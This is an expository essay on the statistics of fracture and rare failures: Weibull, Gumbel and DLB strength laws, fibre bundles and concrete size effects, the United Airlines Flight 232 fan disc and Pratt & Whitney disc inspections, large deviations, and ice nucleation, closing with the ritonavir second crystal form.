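Weibull thought it "utterly hopeless" to expect a theoretical basis for the distribution of properties such as strength, and recommended choosing a simple function and keeping it until a better one turned up. He fitted his own function to the strength of cotton fibres, the breadth of beans and the heights of British men. His fits have a third parameter, a stress below which nothing fails, so m describes only the scatter above that threshold. For the yield strength of 389 specimens of a Swedish steel he found m = 2.9, similar to the value for nacre, with a threshold of 38.6 kg/mm². A two-parameter law with the same overall scatter would have m of about 22.

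The Weibull modulus m is also not always a constant of the material. *Finite Element Analysis of the Size Effect on Ceramic Strength* simulated ceramic specimens of four sizes in three kinds of loading test. Their strength fell with volume much as Weibull's law predicts, but the fitted m rose with volume.

### Which flaws lead to which law

Griffith's formula relates the Weibull modulus to the distribution of crack lengths. Suppose the number of cracks longer than w falls as w^(−γ), where γ is now an exponent, not a surface energy. A crack of length w spreads at a stress proportional to w^(−1/2), so the number that spread at stress s grows as s^(2γ). The Weibull modulus m is therefore 2γ. *Statistical Models of Fracture* (Alava, Nukala and Zapperi, 2006) gives the same argument for any power law that relates crack length to stress at the tip. With γ = 5, a thousandfold increase in volume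 makes the longest crack about four times longer and halves the strength, as the table shows for m = 10.

Different distributions of flaw sizes give different strength distributions. *A general strength distribution function for brittle materials* (1992) writes the failure probability as 1 − exp(−N), where N is the mean number of critical defects in the part, and obtains Weibull's law for one particular distribution of flaw sizes.

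If the number of cracks longer than w instead falls exponentially, as e^(−w/w₀), long cracks are much rarer. The longest crack among N sites then has a length of about w₀ ln N, and the strength falls only as 1/√(ln N). This is the Duxbury-Leath-Beale (DLB) form, whose survival probability is

S = exp[−N e^(−(σ₀/σ)²)],

where σ₀ is a constant of the material. Going from a million sites to a billion makes the longest crack 1.5 times as long and reduces the strength by 18 per cent, against 50 per cent for a Weibull material with m = 10. An engineer who fitted Weibull's law to such samples would find an m of about 28 at a million sites and 41 at a billion.

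Extreme-value statistics, the theory of the largest or smallest of many random values, explains why only a few forms of the strength distribution can persist as a part grows. *Fracture strength of disordered media* (Manzato, Shekhawat and colleagues, 2011) treats the weakest-link assumption as a coarse-graining. A square sheet survives a stress if all four of its quarters survive it, so its survival probability is the fourth power of a quarter's. Mathematicians have shown that this operation has only three fixed points after the stress is shifted and rescaled, the Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet forms, and only the first two matter for fracture. Crack lengths that follow a power law lead to the Weibull form. Exponentially distributed crack lengths lead through the DLB form to the Gumbel form, whose survival probability is exp(−e^x), where x is the shifted and rescaled stress.

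Engineers usually reject the Gumbel form for fracture because it gives a small probability to negative strengths, which are impossible. Manzato and colleagues answer that a bell curve can describe test scores well even though scores are never negative. Their own reservation is that the distribution of strengths approaches the Gumbel form very slowly as the sample grows. For the Gumbel form to be accurate to 10 per cent at one standard deviation from the centre, a sample needs about 10¹⁸ sites, and at two standard deviations it needs about 10²⁶⁴. By comparison, a bell curve is that accurate out to about three standard deviations for the sum of 3,000 waiting times like those in the radioactive-decay example.

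The choice of distribution matters most for predicting rare failures. Weibull and Gumbel forms fitted to the median strength of a million-site DLB material, and to the slope of its strength distribution there, are hard to tell apart from the DLB form near the median. At half the median stress, the DLB form gives a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, the Weibull form 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the Gumbel form 5 × 10⁻⁷. Both fits overestimate the risk here, but if the true distribution were Weibull and an engineer assumed DLB, the engineer would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten billion. Manzato and colleagues therefore call for a theory of the material's own flaws for extrapolating into the tail. Weibull's law is safe to extrapolate when the flaws follow a power law, because the tail then has the right form.

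### Cracks that interact and grow

In Weibull's chain, the links are independent, no link takes over another's load, and the chain fails when the first link breaks. Independence is the obvious assumption to doubt, because real cracks change the stress around them over long distances.

Manzato and colleagues tested the weakest-link assumption in a random fuse network, where electric current stands in for stress and a burnt-out fuse for a break. They removed between 5 and 35 per cent of the fuses at random to create the initial cracks, then raised the voltage. Each time a fuse burned out, they recalculated the currents everywhere, so every crack influenced every other. They typically simulated 100,000 networks of each kind, up to 1,024 fuses wide. Once the quarters of a network were at least 32 fuses wide, the probability that the whole network survived was almost exactly the fourth power of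 the probability that one quarter did. Interactions between distant cracks contribute a correction that should shrink as 1/L², where L is the width of the network, but it was too small for the simulations to detect.

The interactions did matter at short range. A few fuses burned out before the collapse and joined neighbouring cracks. At peak load the crack lengths still followed an exponential distribution, but with a different slope than at the start. The DLB form still held, with different constants, except in networks that had lost more than about 30 per cent of their fuses.

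Bertalan and colleagues then tested whether the Weibull form is equally robust. In one set of networks they planted cracks with power-law lengths, as in a brittle ceramic. The strengths followed Weibull's law with modulus m = 2γ, where γ is the exponent of the crack-length distribution at peak load, not of the planted one. The exponent always rose during loading, in some configurations almost threefold. They attribute part of the rise to cracks joining and cannot explain the rest. As far as these two-dimensional networks represent real ceramics, an engineer who measured the exponent before loading and doubled it would underestimate m, and so overestimate both the scatter and the size effect.

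In the other set there were no initial cracks, and every fuse had a random strength drawn from a Weibull distribution with modulus m. If the first broken fuse brought down the network, the network's strength would follow Weibull's law with the same m. The weakest of n fuses breaks at about n^(−1/m) of the typical strength. If its neighbours, usually of typical strength, then carry 30 per cent more current, they burn out only when 1.3 n^(−1/m) exceeds 1, so n must be below 1.3^m. That limit is about 14 fuses for m = 10 and about 700 for m = 25. In larger networks the first break does not spread.

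The estimate of Bertalan and colleagues has the same form and requires m to exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of elements. It gives only the scaling, not an exact threshold, because a sharp crack concentrates stress far more than one missing fuse does. In their simulations with m = 25, small networks followed Weibull's law, but larger ones, up to 128 fuses wide, departed from it. For m = 1.5 and m = 4, the strengths fitted the DLB form. A long crack in such a network needs many weak fuses in a row, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the crack's length.

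Manzato and colleagues found that the weakest-link assumption holds in large samples, while Bertalan and colleagues found that it fails. The findings differ because they concern links of different sizes. A single fuse is too small to count as a link, because its failure need not spread, but a block of fuses large enough to contain the start of a runaway crack can serve as one. The DLB form obeys the fourth-power rule exactly, so a material can be a weakest-link system on the scale of such blocks and still not follow Weibull's law.

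Bertalan and colleagues cite tests in which the DLB form fits highly porous ceramics, paper and single-fibre composites better than Weibull's. For measured data, they recommend raising each strength to a negative power and fitting a Gumbel form to the results, with the power chosen as part of the fit. With samples of 200 simulated strengths, this method predicted the low-strength tail about two orders of magnitude beyond the data more accurately than Weibull's law did. The method still has to be checked for each material. Kawamura and colleagues note that nobody has established precisely where the Weibull and Gumbel forms hold for disordered solids.

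### Load sharing in fibre bundles

A rope is the simplest system in which the load of a broken part passes to others. F. T. Peirce introduced the fibre bundle model for textiles in 1926. It consists of N parallel fibres with random strengths. In the version with equal load sharing, rigid clamps divide a broken fibre's load equally among the remaining fibres.

*Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles* (Pradhan, Hansen and Chakrabarti, 2008) considers a bundle of N fibres with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. When each surviving fibre carries a force x, a fraction x of the fibres has broken, so the bundle carries N x(1 − x). This is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals N/4, so half the fibres break before the bundle fails. If the load per original fibre is 0.2, the fibres weaker than 0.2 break first and the survivors then carry 0.25 each. This breaks more fibres and raises the load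 on each survivor to 0.267, and the process stops with 28 per cent of the fibres broken. If the load per original fibre is 0.26, which exceeds the maximum of 0.25, the process continues until every fibre has broken.

A thousand such fibres in series would break at a force of about 0.001, the strength of the weakest. In parallel, a thousand or a million would carry 0.25 each. The strength of a thousand-fibre bundle varies by only about 3 per cent between samples, and larger bundles vary less. Bundle strength is therefore self-averaging, like stiffness, even though the fibres vary as much as those in series.

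Most real clamps and matrices give way a little, so the fibres near a break take more of its load than distant ones. In the extreme case, local load sharing, only the nearest surviving fibres take it. A cluster of breaks then overloads the fibres at its edge, as a crack does. In the simulations in *Failure properties of fiber bundle models*, strength fell as 1/log N, so a bundle of a million fibres would have half the strength per fibre of a bundle of a thousand. Local sharing brings back a size effect, though a much weaker one than a chain of the same fibres would have. *The local load sharing fiber bundle model in higher dimensions* (Sinha, Kjellstadli and Hansen, 2015) placed the fibres in one to five dimensions and found that the gap between local and equal sharing shrinks as a power of the dimension.

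Whether the first break is fatal depends on how much the fibres vary in strength. If the surviving fibres share the load equally and strengths are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, a sixth of the fibres break before the bundle does. If strengths are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the first break destroys the bundle, because the survivors are too similar in strength to stop the cascade. *Local load sharing fiber bundles with a lower cutoff of strength disorder* studies the same effect with shorter-range load sharing on a lattice 257 fibres wide. Raising the minimum strength can make failure sudden instead of gradual, although at a higher load.

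### Crack arrest and the size effect in concrete

Many solids crackle under load, which indicates that cracks start, run a short way and stop. Bertalan and colleagues give paper, granite, antler bone, wood and composites as examples. Engineers design advanced composites to undergo many local failures before they finally break. In these quasi-brittle materials, the first broken link is an early event in the failure and often not the decisive one.

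Concrete is the standard example. Ahead of a crack tip in concrete is a fracture process zone, a region of many small cracks that still carries some load. Its size depends mainly on the material's internal structure, so it does not grow in proportion to the beam. In a small beam, the zone takes up much of the cross-section, and the stress spreads out as in a bundle with wide load sharing. In a very large beam, the zone is a tiny fraction of the cross-section, and the crack behaves like a Griffith crack.

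The engineer Zdeněk Bažant described the transition with a formula that *Stress-Strain Behavior of Cementitious Materials with Different Sizes* sets out for specimens of the same shape:

σ = B f (1 + d/d₀)^(−1/2),

where f is the tensile strength, d the size of the specimen, and B and d₀ constants that come from tests. When d is much smaller than d₀, strength is independent of size. It is 0.71 of that value at d = d₀, 0.30 at ten times d₀ and 0.10 at a hundred times d₀. In the large-size limit the strength falls as 1/√d, as Griffith's formula requires if the crack is a fixed fraction of the specimen.

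This formula would hold even for beams without any random variation, because a larger beam releases more energy for each unit of crack growth. *SFEM Analysis of Beams with Scaled Lengths* separates this energetic size effect from the statistical one in concrete. Bažant and Pang (2006), in *Statistical Mechanics of Safety Factors and Size Effect in Quasibrittle Fracture*, report that for most of the twentieth century engineers attributed the whole size effect to Weibull's statistics. Making a specimen ten times larger in every direction halves its strength according to Weibull's law with m = 10, but reduces it to less than a third according to Bažant's law in the large-size limit.

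How far strength keeps falling with size depends on whether the largest crack keeps growing with the structure. Kim and Eo objected that in real structures it does not. They added a constant term to the strength formula, 0.15 f in one version, a change that *Stress-Strain Behavior of Cementitious Materials* also describes. With B = 1, a specimen a hundred times larger than d₀ then keeps a quarter of the tensile strength instead of a tenth.

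Strength is again a matter of chance in structures without a large crack, which fail when one starts. Le and Bažant, in *Mechanistic Modeling of Strength Distribution of Quasibrittle Structures*, model such a structure as a chain of representative volumes, each just large enough for a large crack to start in it. These volumes are big in concrete, so an ordinary beam contains too few of them for Weibull's law, which needs many links. In the version of the model by Le, Zdeněk Bažant and Martin Bazant (2011), structures become brittle in the limit of large size. The same concrete can therefore tolerate local damage in a laboratory specimen but behave as a weakest-link system in a dam, so a safety factor based on laboratory tests may not be enough for the dam.

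### What averaged properties can predict

Young's modulus and the energy needed to create new surface are averages over many atoms or grains, and they predict strength well when the crack's length is known. In Griffith's tests, cracks ranged from 4 to 23 millimetres in length, yet the product of breaking stress and the square root of crack length stayed within about 5 per cent of its mean. Without the crack's length, these averages give little more than an upper limit on strength. Griffith estimated the greatest possible strength of his glass at about 11,000 MPa, 64 times what his ordinary rods withstood.

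Average strength from tests is more useful, but it applies only to one size, type of loading and surface condition. In a system with wide load sharing, such as a rope of many fibres that slip a little, engineers can scale it up with few corrections. In a weakest-link system they also need m or, better, the distribution of flaws. Even then, a small test series leaves the probability of rare failures uncertain. Thirty specimens determine m to within about 14 per cent, so a true value of 10 could easily be estimated as 8.6 or 11.4. The estimated stress at which one part in a million fails would then be 21 or 31 per cent of the median strength. Both estimates assume that Weibull's law holds far below any stress at which a specimen broke.

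## Engineering against flaws that inspection may miss

When a single flaw could bring down an aircraft, engineers cannot rely on the strength of a few test specimens. They limit how long parts stay in service, inspect them, and add backup systems in case a part breaks anyway. All three safeguards failed in the crash of United Airlines Flight 232.

### The fan disc of Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a DC-10 with 296 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet when the fan disc of its tail engine burst. The disc, a 168-kilogram titanium forging, held the blades at the front of the engine. Its fragments cut two of the three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls, and the break-up of the engine disabled the third. The crew steered with the thrust of the other two engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of injuries a month later.

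The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) traces the break to a speck of "hard alpha", titanium that has absorbed too much nitrogen while molten and become brittle. The speck lay on the wall of the disc's central hole, or bore, where the stress is highest. Machining had probably knocked some of it out, leaving a cavity 1.4 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres deep.

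The metal there cracked in the disc's first few flights. Each take-off and landing then lengthened the crack slightly and left a ridge on the broken surface, and the number of ridges nearly matched the disc's 15,503 flights. The crack grew slowly while it was short. In the last 760 flights, about 5 per cent of the disc's life, the crack's length grew from 12 to 31 millimetres and its depth tripled from 4.6 to 14 millimetres.

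General Electric, which made the disc, had inspected it in the factory with ultrasound and acid etching. Ultrasound reflects from cracks and voids, but the speck may have had neither at the time. Etching shows changes in the metal at the surface, but the company etched the forging before machining away the last 4 millimetres, so the speck may still have been buried. The NTSB concluded that etching the finished disc would have revealed the speck.

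According to records, the disc came from a batch of titanium that the supplier had melted twice under vacuum. GE was about to require a third melting, which dissolves more of the hard alpha. GE recalled six sister discs from the same batch and found hard alpha in one of them, in the thinner metal between the bore and the rim, with small cracks that had not grown. But GE's records listed two discs from different batches with the serial number of the one that burst, and chemical analysis could not settle whether the sister discs all came from the same metal. This mattered because GE and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used batch records to decide which discs to withdraw or inspect first.

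Inspectors in airline and GE workshops passed the disc six times in 17 years. They coated it with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. At the last inspection the crack was 12 millimetres long, and chemical traces on the broken surface show that the dye had entered it. Investigators could not establish why the inspector missed it. The cable that held up the disc ran through the bore and hid part of it, and loose powder may have covered the crack. Inspectors were also used to finding marks near the rim and rarely found them in the bore. They usually worked alone, with little supervision. The NTSB named United's inspection procedures as the probable cause because they took too little account of such human limitations.

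### Safe life and damage tolerance

GE and the FAA had set the disc's retirement age by the safe-life method, in which engineers estimate how many flights a flawless part can make before a crack starts, divide by a safety factor, and scrap every part when it reaches that number, whether or not it has cracked. GE's estimate for this disc was at least 54,000 flights, and the FAA divided it by three to get a limit of 18,000. The disc burst at 86 per cent of that limit.

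The method requires a known wear mechanism and parts that start out flawless. Most of a flawless part's life passes before any crack appears, but a flaw can remove that phase altogether. In 1983 a disc in another type of engine failed after only 256 flights because of hard alpha, even though its titanium had been melted three times.

Damage tolerance starts from the assumption that the part already contains a flaw. The calculation goes as follows:

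1. Find the smallest crack that the inspection can reliably detect, and assume that a crack just below this size exists where the stress is highest.
2. Calculate how much the crack grows per flight. In many metals the growth varies roughly as the third or fourth power of the stress times the square root of the crack length, so a crack four times longer grows 8 to 16 times faster.
3. Count the flights until the crack is long enough to run through the part, a length that follows from a version of Griffith's formula for tough metals.
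4. Inspect again well before then, and keep repeating the inspection.

GE's figures for the discs still in service after the crash show how the smallest detectable crack limits the number of flights a disc can safely make after an inspection. An ultrasonic probe could find a 5-millimetre crack at the corner of the bore without removing the disc from the engine. GE estimated that such a crack would burst the disc after about 650 flights, and the FAA required this inspection at least every 500 flights. Inspectors would therefore have only one more chance to find a crack that had been slightly too small to detect at the previous inspection. With the disc out of the engine and under water, ultrasound could find a 2.5-millimetre crack, which would take about 1,500 flights to burst the disc. GE planned to replace each disc before it had made that many flights after the underwater test.

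Airframe designers had used damage tolerance since 1978, and the NTSB urged the FAA to extend it to engine parts whose failure could endanger the aircraft. Since 2007, US rules have required engine makers to assess damage tolerance for parts with a limited life. The method needs a measured detectable flaw size, a known growth law and a known load. For the Flight 232 disc, the inspection failed but the growth calculation was good enough. GE estimated that the crack was 12.6 millimetres long at the last inspection, against 12.1 measured on the broken surface.

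### Probability of detection

An inspection can find one crack and miss a larger one. A probability-of-detection curve gives the chance of finding a crack as a function of its size. To measure the curve, engineers give inspectors many specimens with cracks of known size, record which cracks they find, and fit a rising curve to the results.

Engineers usually define the detectable crack size as the length at which they are 95 per cent confident that the inspection finds at least 90 per cent of cracks. Finding 29 cracks out of 29 meets this standard, because an inspection that found only 90 per cent of cracks would find all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. Inspectors may therefore miss one crack in ten at the detectable size.

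Repeated inspections make up for missed cracks only if the misses are independent. Three inspections that each find 90 per cent of cracks would then together miss one crack in a thousand. But if a cable hides the same place each time, or if inspectors all expect the bore to be sound, the second inspection is likely to miss what the first one missed. These causes have little to do with the size of the crack, so a detection curve measured on clean laboratory specimens would overstate the chance of finding large cracks. According to GE's analysis, the crack in the Flight 232 disc was long enough for the dye to reveal it at several inspections before the last one. The NTSB said that the unusual metal around the speck may have made the crack harder to see. It recommended more automation and a second inspector for critical parts.

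### Contaminated metal powder in turbine discs

Pratt & Whitney makes some of its turbine discs from nickel-alloy powder, which it presses into solid metal. A foreign particle in the powder can end up anywhere in the disc and start a crack there. According to AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections*, the problem first came to light in March 2020 on a V2500, an engine that Pratt builds with partners. One of its turbine discs had burst and thrown debris through the engine's cover. Pratt attributed the failure to an undetected defect below the surface. American Machinist reported that the company then identified 55 engines of a newer type, the PW1100G, that needed new discs.

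In December 2022 a compressor rotor broke in a PW1100G on an Airbus A320neo, and the crew abandoned the take-off. The rotor was a different part from the turbine discs, but Pratt had used the same method to estimate the risk for both. Aviation Week's *FAA Mandates Pratt & Whitney PW1100G Checks, Reveals Potential New Issue* describes how the company reviewed its parts records and re-evaluated the method. By August 2023, according to Airliner Watch's *EU and US Extend Deadlines for Inspection of Pratt and Whitney PW1100G Engines* (2023), Pratt had listed 201 engines with suspect discs, and the problem could affect more than 900 aircraft.

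These are counts of suspect parts, and contaminated ones are probably much rarer. Pratt can tell from production records whether it made a disc in the suspect period, between late 2015 and the autumn of 2021, but not whether a particle got into it. Only an inspection can clear a disc, and only until a crack has had time to grow, so two failures put hundreds of engines under suspicion.

The inspections have since spread to other parts and engines. In 2024 the FAA replaced its earlier orders for the PW1100G after an investigation found a higher risk in all powdered-metal parts from certain production campaigns. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2024) required ultrasonic inspections of turbine and compressor discs in two related families, the PW1500G and PW1900G. In May 2025 the agency proposed similar checks for the older PW2000, which powers Boeing 757s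 and military C-17 transports. RTX, Pratt's parent company, said operators would not have to ground aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA proposes PW2000 checks over metal contamination*. The FAA adopted the rule in 2026, citing the 2022 rotor failure. The rule requires repeated inspections, as damage tolerance does, because a disc with no detectable crack may still contain a particle.

### Proof testing

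In a proof test, engineers load every part once, above the highest load they expect in service, and discard those that break. This removes the weak tail of the strength distribution, so they don't have to estimate it.

Suppose the strengths of a batch of brittle parts follow Weibull's law with a modulus of 10, and the service stress would break one part in a thousand. Testing every part at 1.5 times that stress multiplies the expected number of critical flaws by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and breaks 56 parts in a thousand, only one of which would have failed in service. The survivors will not break at the service stress unless their flaws grow. By Griffith's formula, the longest crack that can survive the test is 1/1.5², or 44 per cent, of the length that would spread in service, so it can more than double in length before the part is in danger.

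A proof test must stress the part in the same places and directions as service does, without lengthening the cracks in the parts that pass. It also works only if dangerous flaws already weaken the part noticeably. The cavity in the Flight 232 disc was 0.4 millimetres deep, and the crack was 14 millimetres deep when the disc burst. If strength falls as one over the square root of depth, breaking the new disc at its flaw would have taken about six times the normal stress, far more than sound titanium can bear. GE ran a fan rotor above its normal speed to certify the design, but a similar test on every disc would not have found the flaw.

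### Redundancy

Designers can build a system to survive the failure of its weak part instead of looking for that part. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, each powered by a different engine, and could fly and land with only one of the systems working.

The benefit depends on the systems failing independently. Suppose a structure has two load paths, either of which can carry the full load, and each breaks in one flight out of 10,000. If the breaks are independent, both happen on the same flight once in 100 million flights. But if one break in a hundred also destroys the other path, the structure fails about once in a million flights, or 100 times as often. Making each path ten times more reliable would then reduce the failure rate only tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The second path must also be strong enough to take the load suddenly, and somebody has to notice and repair the first break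 before the second path fails.

On Flight 232 all three hydraulic systems were within reach of the tail engine's fragments, so they all depended on one disc and the aircraft was a weakest-link system. The steel ring around the fan could contain a broken blade but not a disc. Earlier accidents had shown that a single event could disable several hydraulic systems. In 1971 a Boeing 747 hit a lighting structure on take-off and lost three of its four systems. In 1981 a Lockheed L-1011 lost three of four when the fan of its tail engine broke loose. In 1985 a 747 in Japan lost all four after a bulkhead burst, and more than 500 people died.

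The NTSB saw no inherent advantage in adding more hydraulic systems and recommended a backup with a different source of power. For existing DC-10s, the FAA required a valve that closes when the fluid in the third system runs low, which keeps the fluid ahead of the tail in the pipes. Flight tests showed that this gives the crew limited but acceptable control. The valve does not prevent a burst, but it should keep a burst in the tail engine from disabling all the crew's controls.

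### Estimates for failures that nobody has seen

In July 1970 Douglas, which built the DC-10, told the FAA that the probability of one engine's failure harming other engines or systems was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this 16 days later. Jim Burnett, a member of the NTSB, argued in a dissent to the accident report that the accident was foreseeable even if it was remote, and that neither Douglas nor the FAA was entitled to dismiss it while there were feasible ways to limit the damage. Douglas later added the valve easily, which showed that such ways existed.

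The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar criticism of the space shuttle after the Challenger accident in 1986. NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times in all, and two were lost.

A failure-free record is weak evidence about very rare failures. If a failure has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. After the Sioux City crash, GE listed 271 fan discs for withdrawal or inspection. If each had flown 12,000 times without a burst, those 3.3 million flights would show only that a disc bursts less than about once in a million flights. Regulators commonly ask that failures that would destroy an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing this directly would take about three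 billion flight hours without such a failure.

Engineers who use such estimates reply that they calculate them from quantities they can measure, such as how often a batch of metal contains hard alpha, how often inspectors miss a crack of a given length, and how fast cracks grow, rather than by counting disasters. They can also check parts of the calculation against less severe events. Between 1976 and 1983, airliner engines threw out broken parts in about 200 cases. Disc failures accounted for 52 of these, and 15 of those caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft. Even a rough estimate can show which of two inspection intervals is safer.

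This is a good defence when the engineers know all the important mechanisms and have measured the flaws and how well inspections find them. The final figure is less reliable, because it is too low if they have left out a mechanism or treated linked failures as independent. Pratt had to revise its risk analysis when a different part failed in 2022. The NTSB wanted better probability calculations for engine parts, but it also supported an industry task force assigned to find other means of control "regardless of the probability of such loss".

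The calculations also assume that the load does not depend on where the flaws are. The stress in a fan disc depends on its shape and speed, and is the same whether or not the bore contains a speck of hard alpha. If one part in a thousand is weak, a load applied to a random part will fall on a weak one about once in a thousand times. But an adversary who can keep trying inputs, as attackers of computer systems do, will eventually find the weak one, however rare.

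## Nucleation and other rare fluctuations

Engineers inspect discs for existing flaws, but a flawless material can also change abruptly through a rare fluctuation. This is a random departure from the typical state, and its probability falls exponentially with its size or the energy it requires. Estimates of these probabilities based on averages are badly wrong, even for coin tossing.

### Where the bell curve fails

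Toss a fair coin n times. The number of heads has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2, and by the central limit theorem it roughly follows a bell curve. A 90 per cent share of heads lies 0.8√n standard deviations above the mean, so the bell curve gives it a probability of order e^(−0.32n). Counting the sequences exactly gives a different exponent. For a share r of heads, Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, derives

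P ≈ e^(−n I(r)), with I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

At r = 0.9 the rate function I is 0.368. The two exponentials differ by a factor of about 120 at 100 tosses and 7 × 10²⁰ at 1,000 tosses. (Both leave out slowly varying factors. With these included, the bell curve overstates the chance of exactly 90 heads in 100 tosses, which is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, by a factor of 74.)

Harald Cramér found the general rule in 1938, in a paper now available in English as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018). He worked on insurance, where companies need to know the probability that claims will far exceed their average. Let X be one of n independent variables with the same distribution, and let λ(h) be the logarithm of the average of e^(hX). The probability that the n variables average about s then falls as e^(−n I(s)), where I(s) is the maximum of hs − λ(h) over h. For a coin that scores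 1 for heads and 0 for tails, λ(h) = ln[(1 + e^h)/2]. At s = 0.9 the maximum lies at e^h = 9, where it equals 0.9 ln 9 − ln 5 = 0.368, as before. Weighting heads by e^h = 9 turns the fair coin into one that lands heads nine times out of ten, for which a 90 per cent share of heads is typical.

The power series of λ contains all the cumulants. Keeping only the mean and the variance gives the bell curve's exponent of 0.32. The excess kurtosis adds 0.034, and higher cumulants add the remaining 0.014. For the sum of 100 tosses the excess kurtosis is only −0.02, which has little effect near the mean, changing the probability of 60 heads by about 1 per cent. But at a fixed share of 90 per cent, its effect on the exponent grows in proportion to n.

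The bell curve can also be wrong in the other direction. Consider the average of 100 of the radioactive waiting times that illustrated the central limit theorem, or of 100 of the evenly spread numbers, when the mean is 1 second. The probability that the average is 2 seconds or more falls roughly exponentially with the number of variables. The exponent per variable is 0.307 for the waiting times, 0.5 for the bell curve and 0.564 for the evenly spread numbers, so such an average is about 100 billion times more likely for the waiting times than for the evenly spread numbers. *Universal and non-universal large deviations in critical systems* (2024) states that the rate function depends strongly on the distribution of the individual variables, which coarse-graining discards.

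### Classical nucleation theory

In a physical system at temperature T, a fluctuation that raises the free energy by ΔG has a probability of about e^(−ΔG/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Ice has a lower free energy than liquid water below 0 °C, but clean water can stay liquid far below that temperature because very small ice crystals tend to melt.

According to the review *Colloidal Hard Spheres* (2023), Josiah Willard Gibbs suggested in 1878 that a new phase starts as a small nucleus inside the old one, and German physicists and chemists turned this into a theory of rates in the 1920s and 1930s. Let Δg be the free energy per unit volume that the water gains by freezing, and γ the free energy per unit area of the surface between ice and water. A spherical crystal of radius r then costs

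ΔG = −(4/3)πr³ Δg + 4πr² γ.

As with Griffith's crack, the gain grows faster with size than the cost of new surface. For a small crystal the surface term is larger, so each added molecule raises the free energy. The slope, 8πrγ − 4πr²Δg, is zero at the critical radius r*, where the cost reaches its maximum, the barrier ΔG*:

r* = 2γ/Δg, and ΔG* = 16πγ³/(3Δg²).

A crystal of radius r* is the critical nucleus. Smaller crystals are more likely to vanish and larger ones to grow. The number of nuclei that form per unit volume and time is

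J = κ e^(−ΔG*/kT).

The prefactor κ depends on how many molecules could start a nucleus and how often molecules join one. It also includes a correction for nuclei that reach the top of the barrier and shrink again. It varies far less than the exponential.

The theory assumes that size alone describes a nucleus, and that a nucleus gains or loses one molecule at a time at rates that don't depend on its past. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the nucleus's tiny curved surface has the same γ as a large flat one.

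### Ice at two temperatures

*Homogeneous ice nucleation evaluated for several water models* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that a droplet of pure water about a micrometre across freezes within about a minute at 235 K, which is 38 degrees below the melting point. The barrier at that temperature is about 53 kT. If γ is the same at all temperatures and Δg is proportional to the supercooling (the number of degrees below the melting point), then the latent heat of ice gives Δg, and the barrier implies a γ of about 0.027 J/m².

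| Supercooling | Δg | Critical radius | Molecules in the nucleus | Barrier | Mean wait for one droplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 K | 21 MJ/m³ | 2.5 nm | 2,000 | 196 kT | 10⁶² minutes |
| 38 K | 43 MJ/m³ | 1.2 nm | 250 | 53 kT | 1 minute |

Doubling Δg cuts the barrier to a quarter, though in units of kT it falls slightly less because the temperature is lower. The rate rises by 62 orders of magnitude. At 19 degrees of supercooling, all the water on Earth would have less than one chance in a billion of producing a single nucleus in the age of the universe. *Homogeneous ice nucleation at moderate supercooling from molecular simulation* (2013) similarly concluded from simulations that ice cannot form on Earth by homogeneous nucleation at less than 20 degrees of supercooling.

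A sample stays liquid only as long as every part of it does, as in Weibull's chain, so the mean wait for freezing is inversely proportional to the volume. A litre holds about 10¹⁵ of the droplets in the table, so it would freeze within a minute at a barrier of 88 kT, whereas a single droplet would need a barrier of 53 kT. The barrier falls to 88 kT at about 29 degrees of supercooling.

### Dust and walls

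Puddles freeze within a few degrees of 0 °C because ice rarely has to start in the middle of pure water. On a solid surface the nucleus can be a cap instead of a full sphere. Its curvature is the same, but its volume is smaller, and the barrier falls by the same factor as the volume:

f(θ) = (2 + cos θ)(1 − cos θ)²/4,

where θ is the contact angle, measured inside the ice between the solid and the surface of the cap. If θ is 180 degrees, the solid does not help at all and f is 1. At 90 degrees f is 0.5, at 60 degrees about 0.16 and at 30 degrees 0.013.

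In a litre of water at 19 degrees of supercooling, a dust grain a micrometre wide with a contact angle of 60 degrees lowers the nucleation barrier at its surface from 196 kT to 31 kT. Only about ten million of the more than 10²⁵ water molecules in the litre touch the grain, but each of them is about 10⁷² times more likely to start a crystal. With the same prefactor as before, the water starts to freeze within a fraction of a second, even though any chemical analysis that averages over the litre would not detect the grain.

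In *Ice Nucleation on Carbon Surface Supports the Classical Theory for Heterogeneous Nucleation*, Cabriolu and Li (2015) computed ice nucleation rates on carbon and found that classical theory fits them well. But a single contact angle leaves out much of what makes a surface effective at nucleating crystals. *Colloidal Hard Spheres* cites simulations of spheres that crystallize at a wall. A crystalline layer forms on a flat wall once the fluid reaches 98 per cent of its freezing density. On a wall patterned like the crystal, the layer forms at 29 per cent, while a wall whose pattern does not match can prevent it from forming.

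### The second crystal form of ritonavir

In 1996, Abbott Laboratories began selling the AIDS drug ritonavir in gel capsules under the name Norvir. The company knew of only one crystal form of the drug, Form I. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* recounts that in 1998 a much less soluble crystal, Form II, precipitated in the capsules, which then no longer dissolved as they should.

According to a transcript of IAPAC's *Norvir Advisory* (1998), Abbott had made about 240 batches without a failure in the dissolution test, and then ten in a row failed. In the advisory, which carries the company's announcement of 27 July, Abbott admitted that it had no solution to the capsule problem. The 240 good batches show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 80. Even at one in 80, ten independent failures in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, so the failures were evidently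 linked. Once crystals of Form II exist, their fragments can act as seeds, and a seed larger than the critical nucleus has no nucleation barrier left to cross.

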